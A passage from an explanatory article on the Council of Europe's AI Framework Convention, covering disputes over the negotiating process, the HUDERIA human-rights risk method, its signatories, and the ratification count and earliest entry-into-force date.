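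The negotiating process is also disputed. Juncher said that 68 representatives of civil society, industry, academia and international organisations had helped make it as inclusive as possible, but Hoxtell found that restricted participation had weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. The number of observers does not settle the disagreement, because they had no access to the drafting group.

### HUDERIA

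The treaty requires governments to manage AI risks but does not specify a procedure. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provides one. HUDERIA is not binding, so a state can meet its treaty obligations in another way.

The CAI developed the method alongside the treaty. In June 2024 Fairchild said that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, was leading work on a general risk framework that countries could use. Canada had contributed a case study from its immigration department, which already used many AI systems. He expected the work to help with questions such as how to deal with bias, which the treaty covers only in general terms.

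### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The Framework Convention was not yet in force in early December 2026. In late October, Overheid.nl listed the European Union and twenty states as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and no second ratification had been reported by early December.

Fifteen of the twenty states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None of the fifteen is an EU member, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries. The other five signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru also took part in the negotiations as non-member states but have not signed.

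The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so four more are needed. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if all four ratifications came in December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

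Countries that did not take part in the negotiations cannot join until that date. The Committee of Ministers may then invite them, but only if every state already bound by the treaty agrees. Brazil, a participant in CDNET, is one of the countries that cannot yet sign.
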